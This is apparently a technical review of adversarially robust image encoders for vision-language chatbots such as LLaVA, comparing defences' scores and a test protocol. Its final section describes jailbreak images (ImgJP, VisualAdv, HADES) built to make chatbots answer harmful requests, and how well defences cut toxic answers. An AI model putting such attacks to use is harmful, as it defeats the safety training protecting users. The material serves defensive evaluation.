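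Testing a defence that adds randomness requires an attack that averages over that randomness. A 2018 defence that randomly resized and padded each image kept 32.8% accuracy in its developers' strongest test. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero by averaging the gradient over many randomly resized and padded versions of the image. Malik and colleagues tried a similar defence on chatbots that use the original CLIP, adding noise to each image before encoding it. With strong noise, the average cosine between attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and much of the caption quality returned, even when the attack averaged over noisy copies. They present it only as a defence against attackers who don't know exactly what the system does to the image, because it doesn't provide the same benefit against a fully adaptive attacker.

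### A short test protocol

1. State the radius, the image size and what the attacker knows. For an encoder with public weights, assume the attacker has them.
2. Measure the worst-case cosine and the scaled shift on about 1,000 images, using APGD with a random start. Report the worst 5% of images as well as the median, and give the distance between unrelated images.
3. Run all four parts of AutoAttack on zero-shot classification, and score each image by its worst result.
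4. Run the staged attack on at least 500 images through each chatbot. Attack the original CLIP in the same way, and distrust the test if its captions survive.
5. Run targeted attacks for at least 10,000 iterations, and report the number of attempts along with the success rate.
6. Double the iterations and add restarts until the scores stop falling.
7. Try random noise and images from a similarly trained encoder. Investigate every image on which these succeed and the direct attack fails.
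8. Increase the radius until accuracy reaches the level of guessing.
9. Design at least one attack around the defence's own loss, such as an attack on the patch vectors.
10. Publish the weights and the attack code, so that other people can try to do better.

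## Results on captioning, question answering and classification

Few published evaluations follow that whole protocol, and the ranking of the encoders varies between evaluations. The scores below are CIDEr for captioning and accuracy for question answering and classification. The robust encoders were trained at a radius of 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

### Sim-CLIP's own tests

Hossain and Imteaj put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. They attacked 500 randomly chosen images per dataset and used every test image for the unaltered scores. The captioning sets were COCO and Flickr30k. The question sets were OKVQA and VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. With LLaVA they got:

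| Encoder | COCO, unaltered | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | OKVQA, 4/255 | VizWiz, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.9 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| TeCoA | 110.3 | 75.6 | 35.3 | 32.3% | 18.3% |
| FARE | 119.4 | 83.5 | 41.6 | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | **122.3** | **90.3** | **44.3** | **38.5%** | **22.3%** |

With OpenFlamingo, Sim-CLIP also beat FARE on attacked COCO images, scoring 60.5 against 56.1 at 4/255. FARE led only in question answering at 2/255, by 0.1 and 0.6 points with OpenFlamingo and by 2 points on VizWiz with LLaVA. In their conclusion, Hossain and Imteaj put Sim-CLIP's gain on COCO at up to 7.6 points at 8/255, but their results table shows a 7.6-point lead over FARE at 2/255 and a lead of at most 6.2 at 8/255.

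The targeted test used five false or fraudulent messages with 20 images each, for a total of 100 attempts per encoder at 4/255. Attacks on the original CLIP produced the attacker's text every time. Against the encoders trained at 2/255, the attack succeeded 5 times for TeCoA, 3 times for FARE and once for Sim-CLIP. It never succeeded against those trained at 4/255. The difference between one success and three in 100 could easily be chance, and zero in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

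Caption scores during these attacks differed more clearly, at 84.7 with Sim-CLIP, 75.3 with FARE and 64.4 with TeCoA. A similar test in *Double Visual Defense*, with 60 attempts per encoder, gave 80.4 for FARE and 65.2 for TeCoA, so these figures look sound.

All five messages were largely unrelated to the pictures, which makes the attack harder. Liu and colleagues found that their AdPO encoder failed when the target text was close to the truth. For example, it described people walking down a busy street as playing there.

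Attacks succeed more often at larger radii, but the studies disagree about where the increase begins. At 8/255, one of the 60 attempts on FARE in *Double Visual Defense* succeeded, while Malik and colleagues found that most of theirs did. Malik and colleagues ran twice as many iterations, used different target texts and had retrained FARE for larger images. At 16/255, 65% of the attempts on FARE in *Double Visual Defense* succeeded, compared with 27% for TeCoA. TeCoA's lower rate may not mean that it represents images better. Its captions were already the least accurate among the robust encoders at 4/255, and when a model's output depends little on the image, it is hard to control that output by altering the image.

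### Why FARE scores 83.5 in one paper and 40.9 in another

Schlarmann and colleagues ran the same kind of test on LLaVA-1.5, with 500 attacked COCO images and a radius of 4/255, and got 40.9 for FARE, 35.3 for TeCoA and 3.1 for the original CLIP. Hossain and Imteaj report 83.5, 75.6 and 13.5 for the same three encoders. Even the original CLIP, which neither group retrained, scores more than four times as high in Hossain and Imteaj's test.

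The results probably differ because the two groups used different attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues used their staged attack. Hossain and Imteaj don't give the number of steps or the precision of their untargeted test attack, but several of their results suggest it was weaker.

The clearest evidence comes from OpenFlamingo. FARE's COCO score at 4/255 was 55.6 under the older single attack and 21.7 under the staged one, while Hossain and Imteaj report 53.5 and 56.1 for the two FARE encoders. A weaker attack is therefore enough to explain the whole gap for this model.

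With LLaVA, the original CLIP scored 12.9 under Malik and colleagues' single APGD run at 4/255, close to Hossain and Imteaj's 13.5.

Hossain and Imteaj's untargeted attack also did less damage to captions than their targeted one for all seven encoders. With FARE trained at 2/255, LLaVA's captions scored 86.4 under the untargeted attack and 23.5 under the targeted attack, which tries to produce a particular message. The two tests used different numbers of images, but an attack that aims only to lower the score should do at least as much harm at the same radius. If it does less, it has failed to find images that would do more damage.

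The effect of the training radius is also reversed. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored higher on COCO with the encoders trained at 2/255 than with those trained at 4/255 (86.4 against 83.5 for FARE, and 93.5 against 90.3 for Sim-CLIP). For FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues reported 31.0 with training at 2/255 and 40.9 with training at 4/255. A weak attack could explain this, because the encoder that produces better captions for unattacked images would still score higher.

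Attack strength explains only part of the gap. Even under Malik and colleagues' single run, FARE scored 67.2, 16 points below Hossain and Imteaj's figure. Part of this difference exists before any attack, since Hossain and Imteaj got 119.4 for FARE on unaltered COCO images, while the other groups got between 102.4 and 108.7. Scaling 67.2 up by the ratio of the unaltered scores gives about 74, which leaves about ten points unexplained. Either Hossain and Imteaj's FARE encoder or their scoring method must have differed from the other groups'.

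At 4/255, Hossain and Imteaj's classification accuracies for FARE closely match those in the FARE paper, so the disagreement is specific to the chatbot tests.

### Scores that cannot share a table

The next table is meant as a demonstration rather than a ranking. Every row describes LLaVA-1.5 on COCO with a FARE encoder trained at a radius of 4/255, and every attack uses the same radius.

| Test | Attack | Original CLIP, unaltered | Original CLIP, attacked | FARE, unaltered | FARE, attacked |
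|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Imteaj | Details not given | 121.9 | 13.5 | 119.4 | 83.5 |
| Malik and colleagues | One APGD run | 121.3 | 12.9 | 108.7 | 67.2 |
| *Double Visual Defense* | Staged | 121.7 | 4.4 | 106.8 | 52.8 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | Staged | 115.5 | 3.1 | 102.4 | 40.9 |

The bottom two rows use the same attack procedure but differ by 12 points for FARE. *Double Visual Defense* notes that it used a different random sample of images, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Sampling can't be the only cause, because the scores on unaltered images also differ, and both papers used all the available images for those. Different prompts or software versions may account for the rest.

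Attacks with the same name can also differ. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* includes an "Ensemble" test based on the staged attack, but it uses only the first stages and runs 20 iterations per human caption instead of 100. The study uses the same 500 examples for every encoder, which makes its own comparisons fairer.

Comparing scores from different papers can be very misleading. Sim-CLIP trained at 2/255 scores 93.5 on COCO at 4/255 in its developers' paper, about twice the 47.6 that AdPO scores in its own. But when Liu and colleagues tested both, Sim-CLIP scored 31.8.

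### The AdPO comparison

Liu and colleagues compared eight defences in LLaVA-1.5, all trained at 2/255. They ran most of the staged attack on 500 random images per dataset. They tested captioning, TextVQA and VQAv2, a dataset of general questions about images. AGH-MAT and AdvSimplex are two other robust-training methods from 2025.

| Encoder | COCO, unaltered | COCO, 4/255 | Flickr30k, 4/255 | TextVQA, 4/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
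|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 30.3 | 15.3 | 8.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1% | 23.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 111.2 | 31.8 | 18.2 | 9.6% | 23.8% |
| AGH-MAT | 110.5 | 29.9 | 19.5 | 9.2% | 24.5% |
| AdvSimplex | 111.5 | 32.6 | 18.9 | 10.0% | 26.1% |
| AdPO | **115.3** | **47.6** | **27.9** | **17.6%** | **37.6%** |

Sim-CLIP ranks third on COCO and TextVQA, joint fourth on Flickr30k and fifth on VQAv2. It beats FARE in every column, including those for unaltered images and attacks at 2/255, but by at most 1.3 points.

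That lead of 0.8 is weak evidence. The rows for the original CLIP, TeCoA and FARE are identical to those in the FARE paper in all twelve columns. Liu and colleagues evidently copied these scores from the earlier paper, so Sim-CLIP and FARE may have been tested on different images. A second run of the staged attack on FARE also changed its COCO score by 12 points, far more than the lead.

AdPO's lead is more convincing. It beats FARE by almost 17 points on COCO and almost 15 on VQAv2. Scores seem to be much more stable on VQAv2, where FARE trained at 4/255 got 30.5% in both the FARE paper and *Double Visual Defense*, despite the different images. AdPO also stayed ahead at radii well beyond its training radius. At 8/255 it scored 42.5 on COCO and FARE scored 25.2, and at 16/255 the scores were 20.2 and 8.2. In Qwen2.5-VL, AdPO training gave 78.3 on attacked COCO images and FARE training gave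 61.8.

### The June 2026 study

Malik and colleagues retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP with each method's official code, at a radius of 4/255 and at LLaVA's usual image size. They compared the two on 500 images from each of two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets.

The comparison also includes encoders that other groups trained on attacked images from the start. ViT-B/16 (AT) was trained only on ImageNet, while the AdvXL encoders were trained on attacked web images with captions. AdvXL-G, but not AdvXLCLIP-L, then had a further round of adversarial training on ImageNet. The figures below are averages over the datasets.

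| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 4/255, one run | Captions, 8/255, staged | Questions, unaltered | Questions, 4/255, one run | Questions, 8/255, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | **100.3** | 9.6 | 1.1 | **54.5%** | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 26.1% | 10.1% |
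| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 35.2% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | **81.5** | **41.6** | 51.9% | **43.0%** | **25.9%** |

Here FARE leads Sim-CLIP in every column. In captioning, it leads on both datasets under every attack. In question answering, its advantage under the staged attack comes entirely from VizWiz, where it scored 23.9% and Sim-CLIP scored 13.2%. On the other three datasets together, Sim-CLIP averaged 13.1% and FARE 11.0%. VizWiz is an awkward basis for ranking the models because the right response to many of its questions is that the photograph doesn't contain the answer, and a model can give that response while recognizing very little in the image.

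The two outside tests therefore rank FARE and Sim-CLIP differently. They used different training radii and image sizes, and only Malik and colleagues trained and attacked both encoders in the same way. That makes theirs the better comparison, though it covers retrained encoders rather than the weights Hossain and Imteaj tested. Neither group found a lead for Sim-CLIP close to the roughly seven points that Hossain and Imteaj reported on COCO at 4/255.

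Both methods trail the large-scale encoders by a much wider margin. Under the staged attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored more than three times as high as FARE on captioning, and it also did better on unaltered images. It has the same ViT-L/14 size as the other two, so network size doesn't explain the difference. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H raised the average caption score under that attack only from 41.6 to 44.2.

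But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's connecting layers and language model to work with the AdvXL encoders, while they describe FARE and Sim-CLIP as plug-and-play methods, which fit an existing chatbot. AdvXLCLIP-L also learned from far more images. The weak result for ViT-B/16 (AT) does show that training an encoder to be robust and then training a new LLaVA with it is not enough. Malik and colleagues conclude that the captions matter because an encoder trained with them learns features that are robust and related to language.

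To predict this before training any chatbot, they fitted a single linear layer from each encoder's features to CLIP's, then attacked zero-shot classification through that layer at 1/255. The AdvXL encoders kept much more of their accuracy than those trained only on ImageNet. This test takes little compute, so someone choosing an encoder for a new chatbot could run it first.

Training LLaVA itself on attacked images added a smaller gain. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this training raised scores under the staged attack from 41.6 to 43.5 on captions and from 25.9% to 30.2% on questions, but lowered scores on unaltered images by 4.0 and 2.5 points. With the original CLIP, it nearly halved the caption score on unaltered images, to 54.8, and gave no protection against the staged attack.

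### Classification

In Hossain and Imteaj's zero-shot tests, Sim-CLIP's advantage is small. At 4/255, accuracy over six datasets averages 24.4% for Sim-CLIP, 24.0% for FARE and 21.4% for TeCoA. Sim-CLIP leads FARE on four of the six, including PCAM, where both encoders do no better than guessing. With 500 images per dataset, one accuracy score can be off by four points through chance alone, so Sim-CLIP and FARE are tied. At 2/255, Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP leads earlier robust encoders by an average of 3.4 points.

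Whether FARE or TeCoA works better depends on the images. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TeCoA as stronger on ImageNet and FARE as stronger elsewhere, and proposes a way to combine them. The tests in *Double Visual Defense* partly support this. On ImageNet under attack at 4/255, TeCoA kept 42.5% accuracy and FARE 35.4%. Across nine unrelated datasets, the two scored about the same under attack, at 23.3% and 23.8%, but on unaltered images FARE averaged 56.6% and TeCoA 47.8%.

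ΔCLIP, that study's own encoder, averaged 56.3% on those nine datasets under attack, about the same as FARE's accuracy on unattacked images. On the car dataset it kept 88.0% accuracy, compared with 12.7% for FARE. It did worse than FARE only on the satellite images of EuroSAT, with 5.0% against 11.1%. The training data probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because ΔCLIP also had a larger network and was trained against stronger attacks.

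### The cost on unaltered images

On clean inputs with LLaVA, Sim-CLIP trained at 2/255 beats the original CLIP on all four datasets, and the version trained at 4/255 beats it on three and ties on the fourth. These results contradict Hossain and Imteaj's statement that the original CLIP is more accurate on clean inputs than the fine-tuned encoders. With OpenFlamingo, both versions beat the original on COCO and do worse on the other datasets. On OKVQA, the version trained at 4/255 scores 32.0%, compared with 48.5% for the original, a much larger loss than the slight one Hossain and Imteaj attribute to robust training.

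Malik and colleagues used the same four datasets with LLaVA, so the scores on unaltered images are comparable. The original CLIP serves as a check on the set-up.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, Hossain and Imteaj | Sim-CLIP, Hossain and Imteaj | Original CLIP, Malik and colleagues | Sim-CLIP, Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 121.9 | 122.3 | 121.3 | 106.8 |
| Flickr30k | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 64.5 |
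| OKVQA | 57.3% | 58.6% | 56.3% | 53.0% |
| VizWiz | 39.3% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 42.5% |

The two groups' caption scores for the original CLIP are within a point of each other, but their scores for Sim-CLIP differ by about 15 points. Liu and colleagues also found that scores dropped, though by less, for the version trained at 2/255. It would be surprising if robust fine-tuning improved ordinary captions, and neither outside group found an improvement.

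Adversarial training lowers accuracy most on tasks that depend on small details. In Malik and colleagues' tests, accuracy on TextVQA was 42.9% with the original CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP. All of these encoders took images of the same size, so resolution can't explain the losses.

Robust fine-tuning also makes LLaVA more likely to report things that aren't in the picture. The POPE benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a given object is present, and combines missed objects and false alarms into one score out of 100. LLaVA scored 86.4 with the original CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 74.3 with Sim-CLIP, while AdvXLCLIP-L scored 83.4. For most users, who will never encounter an adversarial image, a drop this large on everyday questions may matter more than any of the scores under attack.

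Classification accuracy drops most on pictures unlike the training set. In *Double Visual Defense*, FARE lost under 5 points on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 23.7% with FARE and to 19.8% with TeCoA.

### The ranking at the end of 2026

Encoders trained on attacked web images from the start are clearly the most robust, and they also lose the least performance on unaltered images. Malik and colleagues' results support this, as does a separate study, *Double Visual Defense*, in which a LLaVA built around ΔCLIP scored 100.1 on COCO at 4/255, compared with 52.8 for FARE under the same attack. Using such an encoder means training a chatbot around it, so it doesn't help someone who has to keep an existing chatbot.

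AdPO has the best results among encoders that fit an existing LLaVA. Most of the evidence comes from its own developers, but Malik and colleagues also found that it outperformed FARE on both unaltered and attacked images. In their tests, however, both methods scored similarly low under the staged attack, so an outside test might find a smaller lead than the one in Liu and colleagues' table.

Wang and colleagues' caption-based method, DAFT, is slightly more robust than FARE. The team trained both on COCO and attacked 1,000 images per dataset in two stages. With perturbations limited to 4/255, DAFT scored 48.1 on COCO, compared with 45.2 for FARE. Across four question-answering datasets, DAFT averaged 24.5% and FARE 23.6%. DAFT did slightly worse on unaltered images. Its training captions came from COCO, which could favour it on that dataset, and its lead on Flickr30k was only 1.2 points.

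FARE and Sim-CLIP come next, but their results are too close to rank confidently. FARE does better in the better-controlled comparison, particularly on captions. TeCoA performs worse than both in chatbots but is still a reasonable choice for classifying ImageNet-like pictures.

None of these outside comparisons includes SLADE, so its ranking rests on Hossain and Imteaj's own tests. The outside comparisons also lack a staged attack at 4/255 on a Sim-CLIP encoder trained at that radius. Running this attack on the published Sim-CLIP and FARE weights, with the same 500 images, would settle most of the disagreement between the two original papers. It would take only a few hours at the speed Schlarmann and colleagues reported for OpenFlamingo.

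## Results against images built to defeat safety training

Sim-CLIP+ uses Sim-CLIP's training to defend against jailbreak images, which an attacker pairs with a harmful request to keep the chatbot from refusing. Hossain and Imteaj tested the version trained at 4/255.

### The hypothesis behind Sim-CLIP+

Many jailbreak images are made with the same kind of gradient search that Sim-CLIP uses in training. Hossain and Imteaj therefore expected the encoder to give a jailbreak image roughly the same vector as the ordinary picture it came from. The language model would then receive the features of a harmless picture and refuse a harmful request as usual.

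The weak point in this reasoning is the size of the change. Training at 4/255 trains the encoder to ignore changes of up to 4/255, whatever method produced them, but not larger changes, even from the same algorithm. The optimised images in the Sim-CLIP+ tests used radii of 16/255 and 128/255, which are 4 and 32 times the training radius. Some protection at 16/255 is plausible, because an encoder that responds weakly to small changes may also respond less to moderate ones.

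At 128/255 the hypothesis no longer makes sense, because the change doesn't have to be faint. Suppose an attacker blends a photograph x with any other picture y, using pixel values from 0 to 1:

$$z=(1-t)\,x+t\,y,\qquad |z_i-x_i|=t\,|y_i-x_i|\le t.$$

With t = 128/255, the attacker can overlay a half-strength copy of any picture on the photograph and stay within the limit. An encoder unaffected by the overlay would fail to detect something any person could see. At 16/255, the copy would be at only about 6% strength.

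### Optimised images and openly harmful ones

Hossain and Imteaj tested three published attacks. ImgJP searches for one image that makes the opening of a compliant answer more likely across many harmful requests. VisualAdv searches for one that makes a set of 66 derogatory sentences more likely, and the effect carries over to other prompts. Both produce a universal image, which an attacker can pair with any request. The optimised pattern causes the effect, regardless of what the picture shows.

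HADES moves the key words of a harmful request into the image as visible text and adds an AI-generated picture of a harmful subject. The full version, which Hossain and Imteaj used, also adds an optimised perturbation.

Scoring also differs between the attacks. For ImgJP, the chatbot MiniGPT-4 judged the answers to 25 harmful instructions, and a refusal or an irrelevant answer counted as a failed attack. For HADES, the safety model Beaver-7B judged answers in two categories, violence and toxicity. For VisualAdv, Google's Perspective API checked the answers to 100 prompts for six kinds of offensive language. A VisualAdv score therefore measures how often the chatbot is abusive, not how often it gives dangerous help.

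The attacks were run on two versions of LLaVA. One uses the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and the other uses Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had much more safety training.

### Results beside JailGuard and DiffPure

The comparison includes FARE and two defences that leave the original encoder in place. JailGuard makes several altered versions of an input and flags an attack if the chatbot's responses to them vary too much. DiffPure adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise. The tables show DiffPure at the stronger of two noise levels, which worked better throughout. Lower figures are better, and the VisualAdv columns give average toxicity.

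With Llama-2-13B:

| Defence | ImgJP, 16/255 | VisualAdv, 16/255 | VisualAdv, 128/255 | HADES, violence | HADES, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 28.0% | 20.8% | 30.4% | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| JailGuard | 21.0% | 15.0% | 16.4% | 65.0% | **61.0%** |
| DiffPure | – | 17.4% | 15.2% | – | – |
| FARE | 18.3% | 21.0% | 15.2% | 74.5% | 76.3% |
| Sim-CLIP+ | **15.0%** | **14.1%** | **14.2%** | **64.1%** | 73.3% |

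With Vicuna-7B:

| Defence | ImgJP, 16/255 | VisualAdv, 16/255 | VisualAdv, 128/255 | HADES, violence | HADES, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 34.0% | 30.3% | 37.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| JailGuard | 26.0% | 22.6% | 28.7% | **71.3%** | **73.1%** |
| DiffPure | – | **21.3%** | 23.6% | – | – |
| FARE | 24.0% | 26.4% | 25.1% | 77.0% | 74.3% |
| Sim-CLIP+ | **19.3%** | 21.8% | **23.4%** | 72.3% | 74.0% |

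Sim-CLIP+ has the lowest figure in six of the ten columns. It also adds no computation when the chatbot runs, whereas JailGuard needs several responses per question and DiffPure needs a second model. Hossain and Imteaj tested these two defenses only with the original CLIP, so it is unknown whether either would add protection to a robust encoder.

Each toxicity average is the mean of seven columns, one for each kind of offensive language and one called "Any", for answers with at least one kind. An average of 14.2% therefore doesn't mean that 14.2% of the answers were toxic. The "Any" column gives the share of toxic answers, which Sim-CLIP+ lowered at 128/255 from 62% to 34% with Llama-2 and from 65% to 42% with Vicuna. These drops are too large to be chance variation among 100 prompts.

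The lead over the other defences is much less certain. At 128/255, FARE's "Any" figures were 36% and 47%, and DiffPure's were 33% and 42%. With 100 prompts, two defences could differ by several points by chance, so this test doesn't show which defence is best.

### Where the attack images came from

None of these attacks used the defended encoder's gradients. Hossain and Imteaj computed the ImgJP and HADES images on MiniGPT-4, and the VisualAdv images on LLaVA with Llama-2, which they call a surrogate. They made only two VisualAdv images, one for each radius, so they can't have fitted a separate image to each encoder.

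This makes the VisualAdv comparison uneven. They don't name the surrogate's encoder, but it was presumably the original CLIP. If so, the undefended Llama-2 chatbot was tested with an image computed on that same model, while the defended one was tested with an image computed on a different encoder. Some of the drop from 30.4% to 14.2% would then occur because transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. In Schlarmann and colleagues' captioning tests, that difference was 64 points for a FARE encoder.

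The transferred image seems to have had little effect on the defended chatbot. With Sim-CLIP+ and Llama-2, 34% of answers were toxic at radii of both 16/255 and 128/255, although the larger radius allows changes to the image eight times as large. The prompts come from a collection chosen to draw out toxic text, so they may account for most of the 34%. Hossain and Imteaj report no run with an unaltered image, which would settle this.

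The same gap affects ImgJP. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 harmful prompts with an unaltered picture, it complied with 12 of 40 (30%). Hossain and Imteaj report a similar rate, 34%, for ImgJP on the undefended Vicuna model, though the instructions and judging were different. Their transferred image may have done little even without a defence.

Sim-CLIP+ may still protect well against an attacker who lacks the defended weights. Direct attacks are a harder test. *Double Visual Defense* reports that most targeted attacks on a FARE encoder succeeded at 16/255, the radius used in the ImgJP test.

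### What 25 instructions can show

With so few instructions, each ImgJP success rate is uncertain by many percentage points. For an observed rate p from n attempts, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval, with z = 1.96:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Language model | Encoder | ImgJP success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Original CLIP | 28.0% | 14% to 48% |
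| Llama-2-13B | Sim-CLIP+ | 15.0% | 6% to 34% |
| Vicuna-7B | Original CLIP | 34.0% | 19% to 54% |
| Vicuna-7B | Sim-CLIP+ | 19.3% | 8% to 38% |

The intervals overlap widely for both models, but that alone doesn't rule out a real difference, especially since both encoders were tested on the same 25 instructions. Comparing the encoders one instruction at a time is a fairer test.

With Llama-2, the difference between 28% for the original CLIP and 15% for Sim-CLIP+ is about three instructions. At best, Sim-CLIP+ blocked three jailbreaks that had worked with the original CLIP and let no new ones through. If the two encoders were equally good, all three differences would favour the same encoder a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all match. With Vicuna, the difference is about four instructions, and the corresponding chance is one in eight. FARE and Sim-CLIP+ differ by about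 one instruction with each model.

Hossain and Imteaj report a margin with each rate, such as 34.0 ± 0.1, but don't explain it. One run of 25 instructions can give only multiples of 4%, so 34.0% must be an average over several runs. Each run would have been at least two points away from 34%, so averaging them to a precision of 0.1 would take about 400 runs. The margin can't include the uncertainty from choosing only 25 instructions. It also can't show how another optimised image would perform, because all the instructions shared a single image.

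The reduction appears in both chatbots and with both robust encoders, which makes some real effect more likely. But the results all come from the same image and instructions, so they don't confirm the effect independently.

### Figures that do not fit together

Some entries in the VisualAdv table contradict Hossain and Imteaj's definitions. They define "Any" as the share of answers with at least one of the six attributes, including "Toxicity", so "Any" cannot be lower than "Toxicity". Yet for the undefended Llama-2 chatbot at 16/255, "Any" is 43% and "Toxicity" is 48%. "Any" is also lower than "Toxicity" in three of the Vicuna rows at that radius: 52% against 60% with no defence, 48% against 50% with FARE, and 44% against 45% with DiffPure at the weaker noise level.

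Some of the averages are also wrong. The seven entries for the undefended Llama-2 chatbot at 16/255 add up to 150, so their average is 21.4% instead of the printed 20.8%. Hossain and Imteaj write that FARE, at 21.0%, did worse than no defence, but with the corrected average it did very slightly better. In the Vicuna table, an arrow marks FARE's 26.4% as an increase, although the undefended figure is 30.3%. The entries for Sim-CLIP+ with Vicuna at 16/255 average 21.3% instead of the printed 21.8%, so it ties with DiffPure.

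These errors are small compared with the drops at 128/255, where all the "Any" figures fit the definition. But because of the errors, the results don't support the claim that FARE is harmful at 16/255.

Hossain and Imteaj designed SLADE to resist both ordinary gradient-based attacks and optimised jailbreaks, which they call "dual exploits". In the paper's supplement, they report VisualAdv results at 16/255 for LLaVA-13B. The SLADE row contains the same eight figures as the Sim-CLIP+ row in the earlier paper: 34, 4, 16, 1, 10, 4 and 30, with an average of 14.1. The rows for the original CLIP, JailGuard, DiffPure at the weaker noise level and FARE also match.

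The supplement lists MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate for these images, while the earlier paper lists LLaVA with Llama-2. Reusing the baseline rows would be normal if the test were the same. Two separately trained encoders are unlikely to match in every column by chance, and the papers don't explain the match, so the SLADE row shouldn't count as separate evidence that SLADE resists jailbreaks. Only TeCoA's row is new, with an average of 17.2%.

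The two papers' results on unaltered images also overlap. The Sim-CLIP+ paper reports COCO scores of 121.9 and 122.3 for LLaVA with Llama-2, the same two scores that the Sim-CLIP paper reports for LLaVA-1.5, which uses Vicuna. For LLaVA with Vicuna, the Sim-CLIP+ paper instead reports that the COCO score fell from 118.9 to 115.3 and accuracy on OKVQA rose from 54.3% to 55.7%.

### Attacks computed on the robust encoders

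Schlarmann and colleagues ran the test missing from the Sim-CLIP+ paper, but with FARE and TeCoA encoders. They ran VisualAdv separately against LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder, then gave each model its own adversarial image along with 40 harmful prompts. They also tested the models without a perturbation. The table gives the number of prompts that led to a harmful answer.

| Attack radius | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
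|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered image) | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

With the original CLIP, an attack at 16/255 doubled the number of harmful answers. The same attack added two harmful answers with FARE and none with TeCoA. This is much better evidence for the basic idea than the ImgJP result, because the attacker had access to the defended model. Protection continued at attack sizes well beyond the training radius of 4/255 and weakened somewhere between 32/255 and 64/255.

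FARE's protection weakened unevenly. At 64/255, its harmful answers about identity groups rose from 3 to 9 out of 11, while those about crime rose only from 1 to 2 out of 13. VisualAdv optimises for derogatory sentences, so the larger rise in harmful answers about identity groups is unsurprising. An attack aimed at eliciting practical help with crimes might produce a different pattern. Schlarmann and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

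The run with unaltered images also shows a limit on what any encoder can do here. LLaVA gave harmful answers to about a third of the prompts, and changing the encoder made no clear difference.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), a separate group, included Sim-CLIP in a larger test in *Robust-LLaVA*. They ran VisualAdv with access to each model's gradients and about 1,200 toxic prompts, then counted the toxic answers with the Detoxify classifier. The last two columns are for LLaVA models built around AdvXL encoders, which were trained on attacked web images.

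| Attack radius | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXL-G | AdvXL-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 238 | **139** | 217 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 422 | **137** | 272 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 454 | **231** | 271 |

At 16/255, Sim-CLIP cut the number of toxic answers by 58%, so the defence works against a direct attack at four times its training radius. At 128/255, the reduction was only 16%, compared with 45% against Hossain and Imteaj's transferred attack on the Llama-2 chatbot. The two tests used different language models and toxicity classifiers, but a direct attack should do more damage than a transferred one. The number of toxic answers with Sim-CLIP also nearly doubled as the radius grew from 16/255 to 128/255.

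FARE did worse than the original CLIP at 128/255, with 626 toxic answers against 541. The table in the main text of the 2025 paper doesn't show this because it is labelled 128/255 but contains the appendix's counts for 64/255. The paper's claim that both FARE and Sim-CLIP improve on the original CLIP is true at 64/255, but not for FARE at 128/255.

Small differences in these counts mean little. Every image allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at a larger one, so a perfect attack could never do worse at the larger radius. Yet the undefended model gave 573 toxic answers at the smallest radius and 503 at the middle one. The search must have missed better images at the middle radius, and chance in a single search can evidently shift a count by at least 70. Sim-CLIP's lead of 36 over FARE at 16/255 is well below 70, and its lead of 87 over the original CLIP at 128/255 is only slightly above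 it.

Malik and colleagues (2026) report the same jailbreak counts as the 2025 paper for the original CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP, so the two papers count as one test of these encoders. The row for LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L also matches the 2025 row for AdvXL-H in every column, although these are different encoders. The new result is for a LLaVA that was also trained on attacked images, which gave 196, 252 and 261 toxic answers at the three radii.

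The AdvXL models have the clearest advantage at the larger radii, though, as in captioning, some of that advantage may come from the retrained language model.

### Why stable features don't stop openly harmful content

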